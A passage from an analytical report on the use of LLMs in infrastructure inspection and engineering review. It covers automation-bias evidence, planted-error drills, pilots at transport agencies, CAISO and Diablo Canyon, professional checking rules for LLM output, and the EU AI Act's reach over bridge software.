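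Highlighted sources can help reviewers or mislead them. When the LLM in Chanda and colleagues' study was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When the LLM was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The groups were small and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so some of the gap may reflect harder questions. But the danger also applies to design codes. In the concourse beam example, the quotation was genuine, so a reviewer who checked only the highlighted sentence would have approved the wrong limit.

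*Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A defect entry could therefore show the description beside the original photograph and last year's photograph of the same component. A written explanation of why the model reported corrosion gives the reviewer more to read but no new evidence. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

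Warning lights have the best direct evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them on 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the earlier trial, the physicians were given six cases, and ChatGPT's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured light with an accuracy score averaged from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

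That could be about half of the harm in the earlier trial, although the models and participants were different. The trial can't show whether the light or the benchmark figure made the difference. The researchers had also inserted the errors themselves, and other LLMs may recognise inserted errors more easily than errors they would make themselves. If several models shared a mistake, the light would be green, and a reviewer who had learned to trust it might look less carefully than with no light.

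Planted errors can measure whether the review works. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations put mistakes into AI advice and see whether staff recognise them, but they do not test the method. Campbell and colleagues similarly recommend that bridge inspectors pass a practical test on known cracks, because neither training nor experience predicted performance well.

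An owner who plants eight errors a day would have 200 after 25 working days. If reviewers caught 160 of them, the catch rate would be 80%, give or take about 6 points. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, made by deleting a defect from an entry, because reviewers are especially likely to miss these. The owner should also count the sound entries that reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. Staff should know that the tests take place, and the software has to remove every planted error before the entries reach the asset register.

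### What a person at the bridge adds

*AI Consilium* describes two trials in which physicians with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. In trials based on written cases, the model has nearly all the information that the physician has, whereas an inspector standing under a bridge has much more information than the model. The trials are therefore weak evidence that human review of infrastructure decisions is an unnecessary expense.

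Human reviewers differ from models partly because they can change what they see. In Campbell and colleagues' study, inspectors found only 21 cracks on weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust, and they found 20 of those with a flashlight in hand. FHWA's inspection teams dragged chains across a concrete deck and struck it with hammers, listening for hollow areas beneath the surface. A model that receives a photograph can't move the light or test the concrete by sound. Local staff may also know things that nobody wrote down, such as which drain blocks every winter.

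An inspector with the authority to stop traffic can also do so on the spot if a bearing has shifted, before anyone writes a report. Reviewers need to be able to reject entries just as directly, because a reviewer who needs three signatures to reject an entry will reject fewer of them.

Being at the bridge does not guarantee a careful or accurate inspection. In one FHWA task, about 40% of the inspectors gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look. In another, only 5 of 22 teams estimated how much of the deck was hollow to within 5 percentage points. Still, an inspector who finds only two out of every three cracks can catch errors that a third model would repeat. To preserve that advantage, inspectors should make their own notes at the bridge before they read the model's.

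### Engineers who learn with the tools

Junior engineers have traditionally learned to recognise wrong answers by working out many answers themselves. If a model drafts the entries and calculations from their first day, they may never acquire this skill, which the review depends on. The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. *Trusting the Tool* cites work on LLM-assisted office tasks in which fluent help made people feel they understood a great deal while they learned the least. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that evaluation of automation bias at that stage of training remains limited.

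The crack trial suggests that the problem predates AI. Most of the inspectors told Campbell and colleagues that they had seen very few real fatigue cracks, which may be why experience made so little difference. Inspectors usually never find out about the cracks they miss, so they learn little from years of work. Approving a model's entries could make this worse by also taking away their practice at searching.

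The same tools could provide the feedback if used differently. An owner could have junior inspectors describe a set of photographs unaided, then show them a senior inspector's findings along with the model's mistakes. Repeating the exercise without the model once or twice a year would show whether the inspectors can still do the work they are supposed to check.

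## Trials and surveys in working organisations

Several infrastructure bodies have tried generative models on their own records, and a few now use them every day. Most published results come from the bodies themselves or their suppliers. These results usually cover time saved, but seldom how many errors the system made or how many of those errors staff missed.

### From bridge records to a repair date

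*Large Language Models (Generative AI) for Enhanced Data Insights in Bridge Maintenance* (2025) describes a proof of concept at Transport for New South Wales, an Australian state agency. It tested LLMs on bridge maintenance logs and inspection reports to see whether they could summarise reports, identify trends and support decisions. The preliminary findings are that LLMs could make the data easier to use and improve predictive maintenance, but that inconsistent data, opaque models and computing needs remain problems. Inconsistent data could easily mislead a planner. For example, if a new contractor writes "spalling" where the old one wrote "loose concrete", a model's summary may show a rise in spalling on bridges that haven't changed. The paper's abstract gives no error rate, which a planner would need before relying on the summaries.

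A Japanese project goes further and calculates when to repair each component. *LLM-Powered Report-Driven Markov Modelling for Large-Scale Predictive Bridge Maintenance in Japan* covers 800 bridges with 10,000 components. An LLM reads the inspection cards and extracts condition ratings, types of damage, past repairs and traffic figures. These data feed a Markov model, which gives the probability that a component moves from one condition to another in a given period (*Synthesis of Service Life Prediction for Bridges in Texas*, 2025). In the Japanese model, the probabilities also depend on the type of damage and the flow of heavy vehicles. The model forecasts conditions over 20 years and picks the repair year with the lowest lifetime cost.

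A simplified example shows how an extraction error moves that year. Japanese engineers grade damage from a (best) to e (worst). Suppose a component has a 10% chance of dropping one grade each year, and the owner schedules a repair for the first year in which the chance of having reached grade d exceeds 20%. After t years, that chance is

from grade c: 1 − 0.9ᵗ

from grade b: 1 − 0.9ᵗ − t × 0.1 × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹

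A component in grade c passes 20% in year 3, and one in grade b in year 9.

| True grade | Extraction error | Correct repair year | Calculated repair year |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | The LLM reads c as b | 3 | 9 |
| b | The LLM reads b as c | 9 | 3 |
| b | The LLM misses a quarter of the drops in old records, so the annual chance appears to be 7.5% | 9 | 12 |

The first error leaves a deteriorating component alone for six extra years. Japanese law requires a close-up inspection every five years, according to Yasuno, so an inspector would probably notice before then. But if the next inspection is five years away, the component has a 41% chance of reaching grade d by then, while the model predicts 8%. The error in the last row is harder to notice because it delays repairs to every grade b component and no single inspection contradicts it.

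A program can catch some misread grades by listing components whose grades improved without a recorded repair. It would flag a component whose recorded grade went from c to b, but it would miss one that fell from b to c if the LLM still recorded it as b.

The paper calls the extraction nearly as accurate as a human's. If its error rate were about 1.4%, the same as that of the model Omar and Moselhi trained to detect spalling, about 140 of 10,000 ratings would be wrong. The error rate may be higher for long reports. *BridgeEQA* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often misread or invented data from Vermont inspection reports as the amount of text grew, and reran those cases on a larger model.

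The Japanese paper also reports an 18% lower lifetime cost and a 23% lower risk of severe damage than with simpler schedules. These are expected values from a model, so they don't show that any owner has saved money or avoided damage.

### Testing priorities with hindsight

An owner can run a system on old records to find out sooner whether it sets good priorities. In *Cognitive Agents for Bridge Inspection Prioritization*, Samsami and Khajehdehi (2026) gave an LLM agent the 2021 records of 3,365 Connecticut bridges. For each bridge, the agent consulted inspection guidance and produced a priority from 0 to 100, an inspection interval and a written reason. They then compared the priorities with ratings up to 2025. They also tested a simple formula based mainly on current condition, and a statistical model trained on the outcomes of other bridges.

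The scores below are AUROCs, so 0.5 means that a method ranked the bridges no better than guessing.

| Outcome by 2025 | Share of bridges | LLM agent | Formula | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any main part fell by at least one point | 24.6% | 0.471 | 0.476 | 0.594 |
| The deck fell by at least one point | 11.1% | 0.471 | 0.472 | 0.615 |
| The bridge entered poor condition | 2.2% | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.521 |

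The agent did no better than the formula on any outcome, and no better than chance on the first two. This is partly because a one-point change may reflect a new inspector rather than a change in the bridge. The statistical model's results should be treated with caution because the paper's conclusion lists much higher scores for it, 0.68 and 0.83.

An agency with limited staff cares most about the top of the list. About 5 of the agent's 300 highest-priority bridges later entered poor condition, compared with 12 of the formula's top 300 and about 7 of 300 chosen at random. This comparison may be unfair to the agent, because bridges that were already in poor condition in 2021 belong near the top but could not be counted as entering poor condition later.

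A licensed bridge engineer who didn't know the outcomes rated 100 of the agent's written reasons and found 98 good or excellent. An expert's approval of the reasons is weak evidence that the priorities will prove right. The engineer also noticed that the agent recommended dangerously long intervals for bridges vulnerable to scour, in which flowing water washes soil away from the foundations. Scour can bring down a bridge suddenly, so an owner should look at such cases separately from the average rating.

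The later ratings are public, so the training data of an LLM trained after 2021 may also include them, although the agent's low scores suggest that this didn't help the agent much.

### Outage requests on California's grid

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, reviews requests to take power lines and generators out of service. An incomplete request can cause problems the next day. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) describes a pilot of Genie, an LLM assistant from the software company OATI. Genie looks for anomalies in the requests, identifies the affected parts of the grid and recommends next steps, citing past requests and operating procedures. CAISO's operators make the final decision.

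OATI created artificial test cases, and operators tested four agents one at a time before combining them, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Separate tests make faults easier to locate, but only a combined test can reveal errors that one agent passes to another. The first measure of success was review time, and CAISO was still working out how long a review took without Genie. GovTech reports that CAISO would set the criteria for success itself, which is better than leaving them to the supplier.

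Genie is now in daily use. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that CAISO receives more than 500 generation and 200 transmission requests a day, which take staff about 40 hours to review. Each night, Genie analyses over 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes. Reviewers still examine the requests in the morning, so the difference between 40 hours and eight minutes is not the time saved. Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, does not report how long review takes with Genie or how many problems Genie misses.

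When asked how to test for missed events, a conference panel that included Khuhro and CAISO's Gopinathan recommended comparing the output with established methods, validating each use separately and keeping people as a second line of defence. Automation bias makes that human check less reliable than it sounds.

CAISO could measure how often Genie misses serious problems with a reasonable amount of staff time. Suppose that 7 of 700 daily requests contain a serious problem, and that Genie flags 6 of them along with 70 sound requests, leaving one problem among the 624 unflagged requests. To find about three misses, staff would need to check a random sample of roughly 1,900 unflagged requests without seeing Genie's analysis. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 310 hours, equal to eight days of the current review work, and CAISO could spread them over several months.

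A product's safeguards also need testing before an operator relies on them. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has built an assistant that answers questions about grid alarms. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) states that the assistant's guardrails "eliminate hallucinations" but presents no test results. At the panel that Khuhro describes, a researcher from a US national laboratory warned that LLMs make up types of grid data and may ignore instructions.

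EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the LLM, so ordinary software can produce an exact table of alarms. But the LLM still writes the explanation beside the table, and it could name the wrong cause. Such an error matters more now that the tool also suggests basic actions. EPRI offers a free demonstration version, which a utility could test on past incidents with known causes.

### Document search at a nuclear plant

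Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) uses a tool called Neutron at Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, to find and summarise documents on operating procedures, past design changes and regulations. PG&E began the rollout in July 2025 and had given all 1,300 workers access by the autumn, according to *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* (2026). Neutron runs on computers at the plant to keep internal documents on site. PG&E describes it as a "copilot" and not a decision-maker, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025).

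Maureen Zawalick, a senior PG&E executive, told The Markup that plant staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching for records. She later said that a team of 12 would typically have needed about 180 days to collect the documents for a safety valve investigation, and could do it in 40 with Neutron. Twelve people working eight hours a day for 180 days would spend 17,280 hours, more than the annual total for the whole plant. The team would presumably have searched only part of the time, so the saving in labour may be much smaller than the saving in days. The 180 days is also an estimate of how long the work would have taken without Neutron, not the result of a comparison.

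Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society accepts that AI can make a narrow document search more efficient, but doubts that its use at the plant would stop there. Dawn Addis, who represents the area in the state assembly, said she had many unanswered questions about safety, oversight and jobs. Trey Lauderdale, who runs Atomic Canyon, which developed Neutron, said the tool was meant to help workers look up information, and that there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running a nuclear plant right now. He considers document search low-risk because workers can return to the old method if the tool finds nothing. He also agreed that riskier uses would need regulation.

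Lauderdale's argument holds when a search returns nothing, but not when it returns most of what a worker needs. Suppose an investigation requires 40 documents and the tool has an independent 95% chance of finding each one. It would find all 40 only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). A worker who receives 38 of them has no obvious reason to search again, and one of the two missing documents might record a change to the valve. PG&E could test for this by repeating old investigations for which it already has the full document lists.

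Kneese's concern also has some support. Executives at Diablo Canyon and Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that the software could eventually play a more direct role in building and operating nuclear plants. A state-appointed safety committee, which first learned of the project from the media, visited twice, in December 2024 and January 2025, and reported no safety concerns. But both visits took place before the tool could search and summarise the plant's internal documents. Each extension of the tool's use needs its own test, even if earlier uses were approved.

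### What the adoption surveys count

Survey wording can make figures on AI use look more precise than they are. Samsami cites a 2026 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC) and the software company Sage, with 951 responses from 49 US states and the District of Columbia. It found that 61% of construction firms were using AI or increasing investment in it, up from 44% a year earlier. Because the question combines use with investment, the figure could include firms that have bought software but not yet installed it. The survey also found that 45% of firms applied AI to office and administrative work, 23% to estimating, and 20% to design and preconstruction.

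With 951 randomly chosen firms, the 61% has a margin of sampling error of only about 3 percentage points either way. That margin doesn't account for the possibility that firms interested in AI were more likely to respond.

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) surveyed more than 2,200 professionals worldwide. 45% reported no use of AI, and fewer than 1% reported that their organisation had fully embedded it. The RICS and AGC results are compatible because they concern different people, and an organisation can use AI for one task without embedding it everywhere.

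Only 11% of the RICS respondents named legal and regulatory uncertainty as a barrier, the lowest share for any barrier listed. Samsami interprets this as a sign that firms haven't examined their legal position. That's plausible, but people who don't use AI may have met other obstacles first.

Neither survey's headline figures separate out public asset owners or show how staff check AI output. If asked "Do you verify AI output?", respondents would probably overstate how much they check. Questions about the last AI-drafted document they used would be more informative, such as whether they opened the original source, how long they spent on it and what they changed. An owner can get even better data from its software logs, which record whether a reviewer opened the photograph before approving an entry.

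### Designing a better trial

A sound trial compares the system with current practice and counts errors as carefully as hours. For a system that drafts defect entries from inspection reports, an owner could proceed as follows:

1. Before starting, write down which decision the system may influence, what counts as a serious error and what error rate would end the trial.
2. Run the system in parallel with the engineers. They work as usual and their entries decide what happens, while the system processes the same reports and nobody involved in the decision sees its output.
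3. Have another engineer compare the two sets of entries with the original reports and photographs, without knowing which set is which. Both sets should use the same fixed fields, because an LLM's writing style could give it away.
4. Visit a random sample of the bridges, including some where the two sets agree, since both may have missed the same defect.
5. If the system does well enough, let engineers use it for a randomly chosen half of new reports. Compare the errors in the final entries and the total time, including the time spent on corrections.

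The blind comparison needs more cases than most pilots include. Suppose engineers make a serious error in 2% of entries and the system in 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the owner would need about 1,140 entries from each, if the entries are independent. At 20 a day from each, that takes 57 working days. With 100 entries from each, the engineers would make about two serious errors on average and the system about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

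From the start of step 5, the owner should log every correction, with the system's original output, the change, the evidence for it, the time it took and the model version. A falling correction rate may mean that the model has improved or that reviewers are missing more errors. Suppose reviewers correct 8% of entries and catch 80% of planted errors in the first month, but correct 3% and catch 30% in the sixth. The true error rate is then about 10% in both months (8% / 0.8 and 3% / 0.3), and the share of entries with an undetected error has risen from about 2% to 7%.

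*Yarra Valley Water betting on AI to predict asset failures* (iTnews) reports that the Australian utility plans to use an LLM to predict failures in its supply network from sensor data. Testing such predictions needs a further precaution, because a utility that replaces every pipe predicted to burst will never learn which ones would have lasted. It could instead seal the predictions for six months while maintenance continues as usual, then compare them with the bursts that occurred. It would be wrong to withhold a credible warning about a large main beside a hospital, so an engineer outside the trial should see those predictions immediately.

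Bridge owners will have to wait longer for some results, so they should store the trial log with each bridge's permanent records, including the entries that reviewers approved unchanged. If an inspector finds a badly corroded girder in 2031, the owner can then check whether the 2026 photographs already showed the corrosion, whether the model's output included it and what the reviewer did.

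## Professional and legal rules for checking AI output

Even if an AI system has done well in a trial, its use must follow the rules on who checks and signs engineering work. In bridge work, the rules with the most legal force rarely mention AI, but they require qualified people to do certain tasks themselves, whatever software they use. Professional bodies provide most of the detailed guidance on LLMs. This guidance is advisory, but an owner can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

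### Who checks a British highway structure

After bridges in Australia, Wales, Germany and Austria failed during construction in the early 1970s, the British transport ministry began to require an independent check of designs and calculations. For all but minor structures, it also required designers to agree their methods in advance, a stage known as approval in principle.

National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025) sets out the procedure for motorways and trunk roads. National Highways has since replaced this version, so some details may have changed. The standard covers new designs, assessments of existing structures, and repairs that affect structural integrity. It binds firms by contract because it forms part of the works specification. Other road authorities can choose to adopt it.

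| Category | Typical structures | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single spans under 5 m | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | Single spans from 5 m to under 20 m that cross at a skew of less than 25° | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 2 | Everything outside the other categories | A separate team, which may belong to the same organisation |
| 3 | Spans over 50 m, movable and suspension bridges, post-tensioned concrete, and structures with critical parts that are hidden or hard to inspect | A team from another organisation, which the approval authority has accepted |

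A repair has the same checking category as the original structure would, so a small structural repair to a 60 m span normally needs checkers from another organisation. The approval authority, which agrees the method and accepts the final certificates, can choose a higher or lower category.

In every category, the checkers do their own analysis and do not exchange calculation sheets with the designers, although the two groups may compare results as they proceed. The approval authority does not review calculations, so if the checkers rely too heavily on an LLM, nobody after them has to repeat the analysis.

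Separate analysis protects against an error in one team's arithmetic or structural model. It protects less against a wrong input, because both teams work from the same approval in principle. If an LLM misread a span and the figure entered that document, both teams could use it. The standard has two safeguards against this. The approval authority has to judge whether the existing records and survey data are good enough, and an assessment requires an inspection of the structure.

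### Treating an LLM's work as a graduate's

The Institution of Structural Engineers applies these categories to LLMs. Its basic rule is that a checking engineer should treat an LLM's work as though a graduate had produced it. The checker has to know how to do the calculation and confirm that the designer followed the right process. The person who used the LLM remains responsible for the output.

Designers should tell the model the structure's country, type and material. They should ask for one step at a time, such as the shear capacity of a column, and require the model to cite clause and equation numbers. The model should explain the calculation, and a person should carry it out.

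Oddly, the Institution supports this last instruction by quoting ChatGPT's own description of LLMs as unreliable at arithmetic. The beam experiments, in which a solver did the arithmetic far more reliably, are better evidence.

Checking an LLM's work as closely as a graduate's is sensible, but the comparison can mislead a checker about what to look for. A supervisor can ask a graduate where a number came from, and a graduate who lacks the knowledge for a task will often ask for help. The Institution notes that LLMs are overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. An LLM also writes as smoothly as a senior engineer, so the checker can no longer rely on clumsy wording as a sign that the writer has misunderstood something.

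For Category 0 and 1 structures, designers may use an LLM to correct grammar or to look for omissions and inconsistencies in their own work. Once they issue the work for review, a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check it and accept responsibility for its correctness. The Institution strongly discourages replacing this engineer with an LLM, because it believes LLMs lack the experience and judgment to recognise subtle but serious errors.

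Category 2 and 3 structures have two further rules:

- The designers record which LLM they used in the documents that they hand over to the checkers.
- The checkers do not use the same LLM, or any tool built on the same underlying model, to support their analysis.

The second rule is necessary because many company tools are "wrappers", which pass the user's question to a commercial model and return its answer under another brand. A designer and a checker could use tools with different names and still receive the same wrong buckling factor from the same model. Each firm therefore has to find out which models its tools use. The rule goes further than National Highways' checking clauses, which require separate analysis but do not forbid both teams from using the same program.

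The same-model rule has gaps. It is unclear whether two versions of a model count as the same one, and a supplier may change the model behind a tool between the design and the check. Models from different companies also share many errors, so changing the model does not make a check independent. The rule also does not apply to Category 1, which includes 19 m road bridges whose collapse could kill people.

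An owner could close most of these gaps by requiring, for every category, that designers record the model's version and the date they used it, and that checkers finish their own analysis before consulting any LLM.

### Advice from other professional bodies

Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, recommends matching the check to the harm that an error could do. Cortis, Edman and colleagues, in *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, describe three levels:

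- Low risk, such as improving the wording of a text. Someone gives the output a basic review.
- Medium risk, such as drafting a technical summary. A competent engineer compares it with known data, calculations or standards.
- High risk, which covers anything that influences design decisions, safety-critical parts, compliance or a formal signature. Engineers formally verify and validate the output, trace it to its source data and assumptions, and arrange an independent review.

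An output's risk level can rise after someone has checked it. For example, a summary of an inspection report starts as medium risk, but if a planner later relies on it to postpone work on a girder, it has influenced a safety-critical decision without the stricter check. Owners should therefore classify each output by the most serious decision that anyone might base on it.

Cortis and colleagues also separate verification, which tests whether a result is correct, from validation, which tests whether it suits its purpose. The calculation for the 12 m beam misread as 9 m would pass verification but fail validation.

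Engineering New Zealand tells engineers to check the wording, context and cross-references of any clause from an AI tool against their own licensed copy of the standard before relying on it. It also tells them to record in the project file which edition they used, how its content reached the tool, and where they used AI.

Licence terms can prevent engineers from using retrieval, in which an AI tool looks up passages in the design standards themselves. Buying a New Zealand standard gives the buyer only a licence to read it. Uploading any part to a third-party AI tool, even a private one, requires written permission. In July 2025 the publisher would not approve any uploads of the joint Australian and New Zealand standards. Engineers may give the tool a summary written by a person, but a summary can leave out an important exception. An infrastructure owner may therefore have to negotiate a licence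 before using retrieval, the method that works best in tests on design codes.

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* recommends that firms give staff a way to report concerns, anonymously if they prefer. It also recommends that firms have a way to shut down an unsafe tool and trace the projects that may contain its errors. Tracing works only if the firm has recorded which projects used the tool. The Institution also advises keeping AI tools from the most junior engineers until they can show that they understand the process themselves.

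It also suggests avoiding some AI tools on rail bridges, main road bridges and power stations, because a shared database of old projects could attract hackers. This suggestion is not evidence that the tools make more mistakes on critical structures.

Samsami reports that the standard on responsible AI use from RICS, the surveyors' institution, became mandatory for members and regulated firms on 9 March 2026. The standard requires AI risk registers but does not specify what they should contain, so a firm might comply with an entry as vague as "AI may make errors, staff to review". A useful entry would name the error, the decision it could affect, the check that should catch it and the person who does the check.

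### What US rules require of the engineer

ASCE's *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgment and cannot be held accountable. It does not include a procedure for checking AI output. ASCE (2025) also treats overreliance on AI as an ethical issue, because it may tempt engineers to take on work beyond their competence.

Engineers' legal duty to check AI output comes from the doctrine of responsible charge, which state licensing laws apply. Samsami takes the definition of responsible charge from a model law by the national council of licensing boards, which binds engineers only in states that have enacted something similar. Under that definition, an engineer who cannot answer questions about a decision risks breaching licensing law, even if no rule on AI exists. For example, if a licensing board asks why a repair uses 12 mm plates, answering that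 the AI model recommended them would not show full knowledge of the work. Before signing, an engineer could ask whether he or she could still defend the recommendation without access to the AI model or its output.

Federal bridge inspection standards require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge. According to Samsami, they do not address the use of an LLM to draft the notes at the office. An owner could address this by having the team leader compare the final text with notes made at the bridge.

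All these rules place responsibility on the engineer who uses the tool. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) proposes also holding the people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety to the standards of engineering licensure. This would extend to software suppliers, but it is not law.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers a bridge

The European Union's AI Act reserves most of its demanding duties, such as risk management and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, its second point covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

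*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

Samsami argues that software for rating the condition of bridges will remain outside the high-risk class even then. The list of high-risk uses is closed and does not include bridges, tunnels or buildings. It covers management and operation, which Samsami distinguishes from design and inspection. Rating a bridge's condition, the task a civil engineer would consider the most safety-critical, would therefore not be subject to the strictest duties.

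The wording supports this argument for an ordinary rating tool. A program that describes rust in a photograph does not manage traffic, and its output affects drivers only after several people have made decisions. But the opposite reading is plausible in two situations:

- The software controls traffic directly. If a system lowers a bridge's weight limit or closes a lane when it detects damage, it takes part in operating the road, and its failure could endanger drivers.
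- The structure belongs to one of the listed supplies. Software that monitors a water main could be a safety component in the supply of water. The Act's own recitals, which explain its purpose, give the monitoring of water pressure as an example of a safety component.

Railways are not on the list, so a rating tool for a railway bridge is even less likely to fall under this entry.

The European Commission's draft guidelines give some support to both a broad and a narrow reading of the high-risk class. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that human involvement does not take a system out of the class, because only its intended purpose counts. The supplier of an automatic weight-limit system therefore could not avoid the high-risk duties by adding an engineer to approve its output. But William Fry, another law firm, reads the draft as limiting how broad the class is. The 2026 amendment also supports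 a narrower reading, since its seventh recital calls for a "targeted" notion of safety component (European Union, 2026). The Commission describes its examples as non-exhaustive, so the lack of a bridge example would not settle whether a bridge system is high-risk.

Samsami is probably right about ordinary condition ratings for road bridges, but the argument is too broad if it extends to water mains or automatic closures. Even a listed system may qualify for an exemption, for example if it only prepares material for a person's assessment. Systems that profile individuals cannot use the exemptions, but rating bridges does not require profiling.

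Samsami describes a hypothetical contractor that buys one platform with five agents for a bridge project. The agent that allocates workers is legally high-risk because it profiles individuals, while the agent that assesses the bridge is not. A contractor that followed only the legal classes would control its staff scheduling more strictly than its search for cracks. Samsami therefore recommends classifying each function separately, with a date and a named owner.

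The most direct advice for control rooms is joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as valves and circuit breakers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partner agencies published it in December 2025. It advises that LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such systems. Under this advice, an LLM could still summarise alarms for an operator, but it should not decide whether to override one. The guidance is not law, and it does not address reports on the condition of bridges.

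### One repair recommendation, from draft to signature

Suppose a British trunk road bridge has a 35 m steel span, which puts it in Category 2. An LLM reads the latest inspection report and drafts a recommendation to bolt new plates onto two corroded girder ends. The table shows what happens if the owner follows both the highway standard and the professional advice.

| Stage | What people do | Where the rule comes from | Force |
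|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The engineer records which LLM wrote it and links its claims to the inspection data and drawings | Institution of Structural Engineers; Cortis and colleagues | Advice |
| Review | The engineer reviews it like a graduate's work and opens each cited clause | Institution of Structural Engineers; Engineering New Zealand | Advice |
| Method | The designer, the checker and the approval authority sign the approval in principle | National Highways | Contract |
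| Check | A separate team does its own analysis | National Highways | Contract |
| Check | That team avoids the designer's LLM and any tool built on it | Institution of Structural Engineers | Advice |
| Signature | A team leader and a senior representative of each organisation sign the certificates | National Highways | Contract |
| Work | The contractor starts only after the authority has accepted the certificates | National Highways | Contract |

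Signatories to Bristol City Council's *Design and Check Certificate*, which follows the same standard, certify that they have used reasonable professional skill and care. This is a weaker assurance than the public might assume, because careful engineers can still be wrong, especially if the inspection report they all relied on did not mention a hole.

In the United States, a qualified team leader would have been at the bridge for the inspection, and the engineer who signs off on the repair would need to be able to explain it. The EU's AI Act would probably not add high-risk duties for this tool, even after December 2027.

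The most serious gap concerns recommendations to do nothing, because the British procedure starts when someone proposes a structural repair or an assessment. If the LLM had described the corrosion as minor and recommended looking again in two years, there might have been no proposal to check. Suppose an LLM drafts recommendations for 1,000 bridges, 100 for structural repairs and 900 for no structural work, and 2% of each group contain a serious error. The procedure would send two of the errors to a check team. Catching the other 18 would depend on whoever read the draft, and those errors can leave a dangerous bridge open. An owner should have an engineer check "no repair" recommendations against the photographs, covering every bridge whose failure would be sudden and a random sample of the rest.

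The rules also leave smaller questions open. The advice on recording the model does not specifically require the engineer to keep the prompt, the input files or the original output, although nobody can reconstruct an error without them. None of the guidance sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. An approval in principle stays valid for three years, during which the corrosion may spread well beyond what the model described, so the owner should have the girder ends measured again shortly before work begins.

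### Whether responsibility catches errors

Nearly all these rules depend on making a named person responsible for the result, but that does not by itself find errors. The Fern Hollow Bridge's load rating contained three faults even though licensing law already applied to the engineers. In the trials that gave physicians wrong advice, many followed it despite being trained to question it.

Defenders of the rules can reply that liability changes what people do before they sign. An engineer who could lose a licence has a reason to visit the bridge, demand better photographs or refuse to sign. The physicians' trials did not put their licences at risk, so the trials may understate how carefully an accountable engineer would check. A firm that expects to pay for mistakes also has a reason to give its reviewers more time.

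The reply is sound as far as it goes, but liability may be too weak on its own. Take an illustrative case in which 2% of drafts contain a serious error, a proper check catches 80% of these errors, and the check costs £400. One undetected error in ten causes £2 million of damage. The expected benefit of the check to the public is

0.02 × 0.8 × 0.1 × £2,000,000 = £3,200

The firm pays only if someone traces the damage to its work. Suppose that happens a quarter of the time and that insurance limits the firm's loss to £100,000. The expected benefit to the firm is

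0.02 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 × £100,000 = £40

The public gains eight times what the check costs, but the firm gains only a tenth of that cost. The check would pay for itself only if the firm expected to lose at least £1 million, including the damage to its reputation.

Good records strengthen the incentive. If the stored prompts, outputs and corrections ensured that investigators could trace the error, the necessary loss would fall to £250,000. A compulsory independent check is still safer than relying on the incentive, because it happens even when the firm would not choose to pay for it.

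An owner can also use the contract to set conditions that make the check effective, such as a daily limit on how many recommendations each engineer may review, the authority to reject any of them, and regular tests with planted errors.
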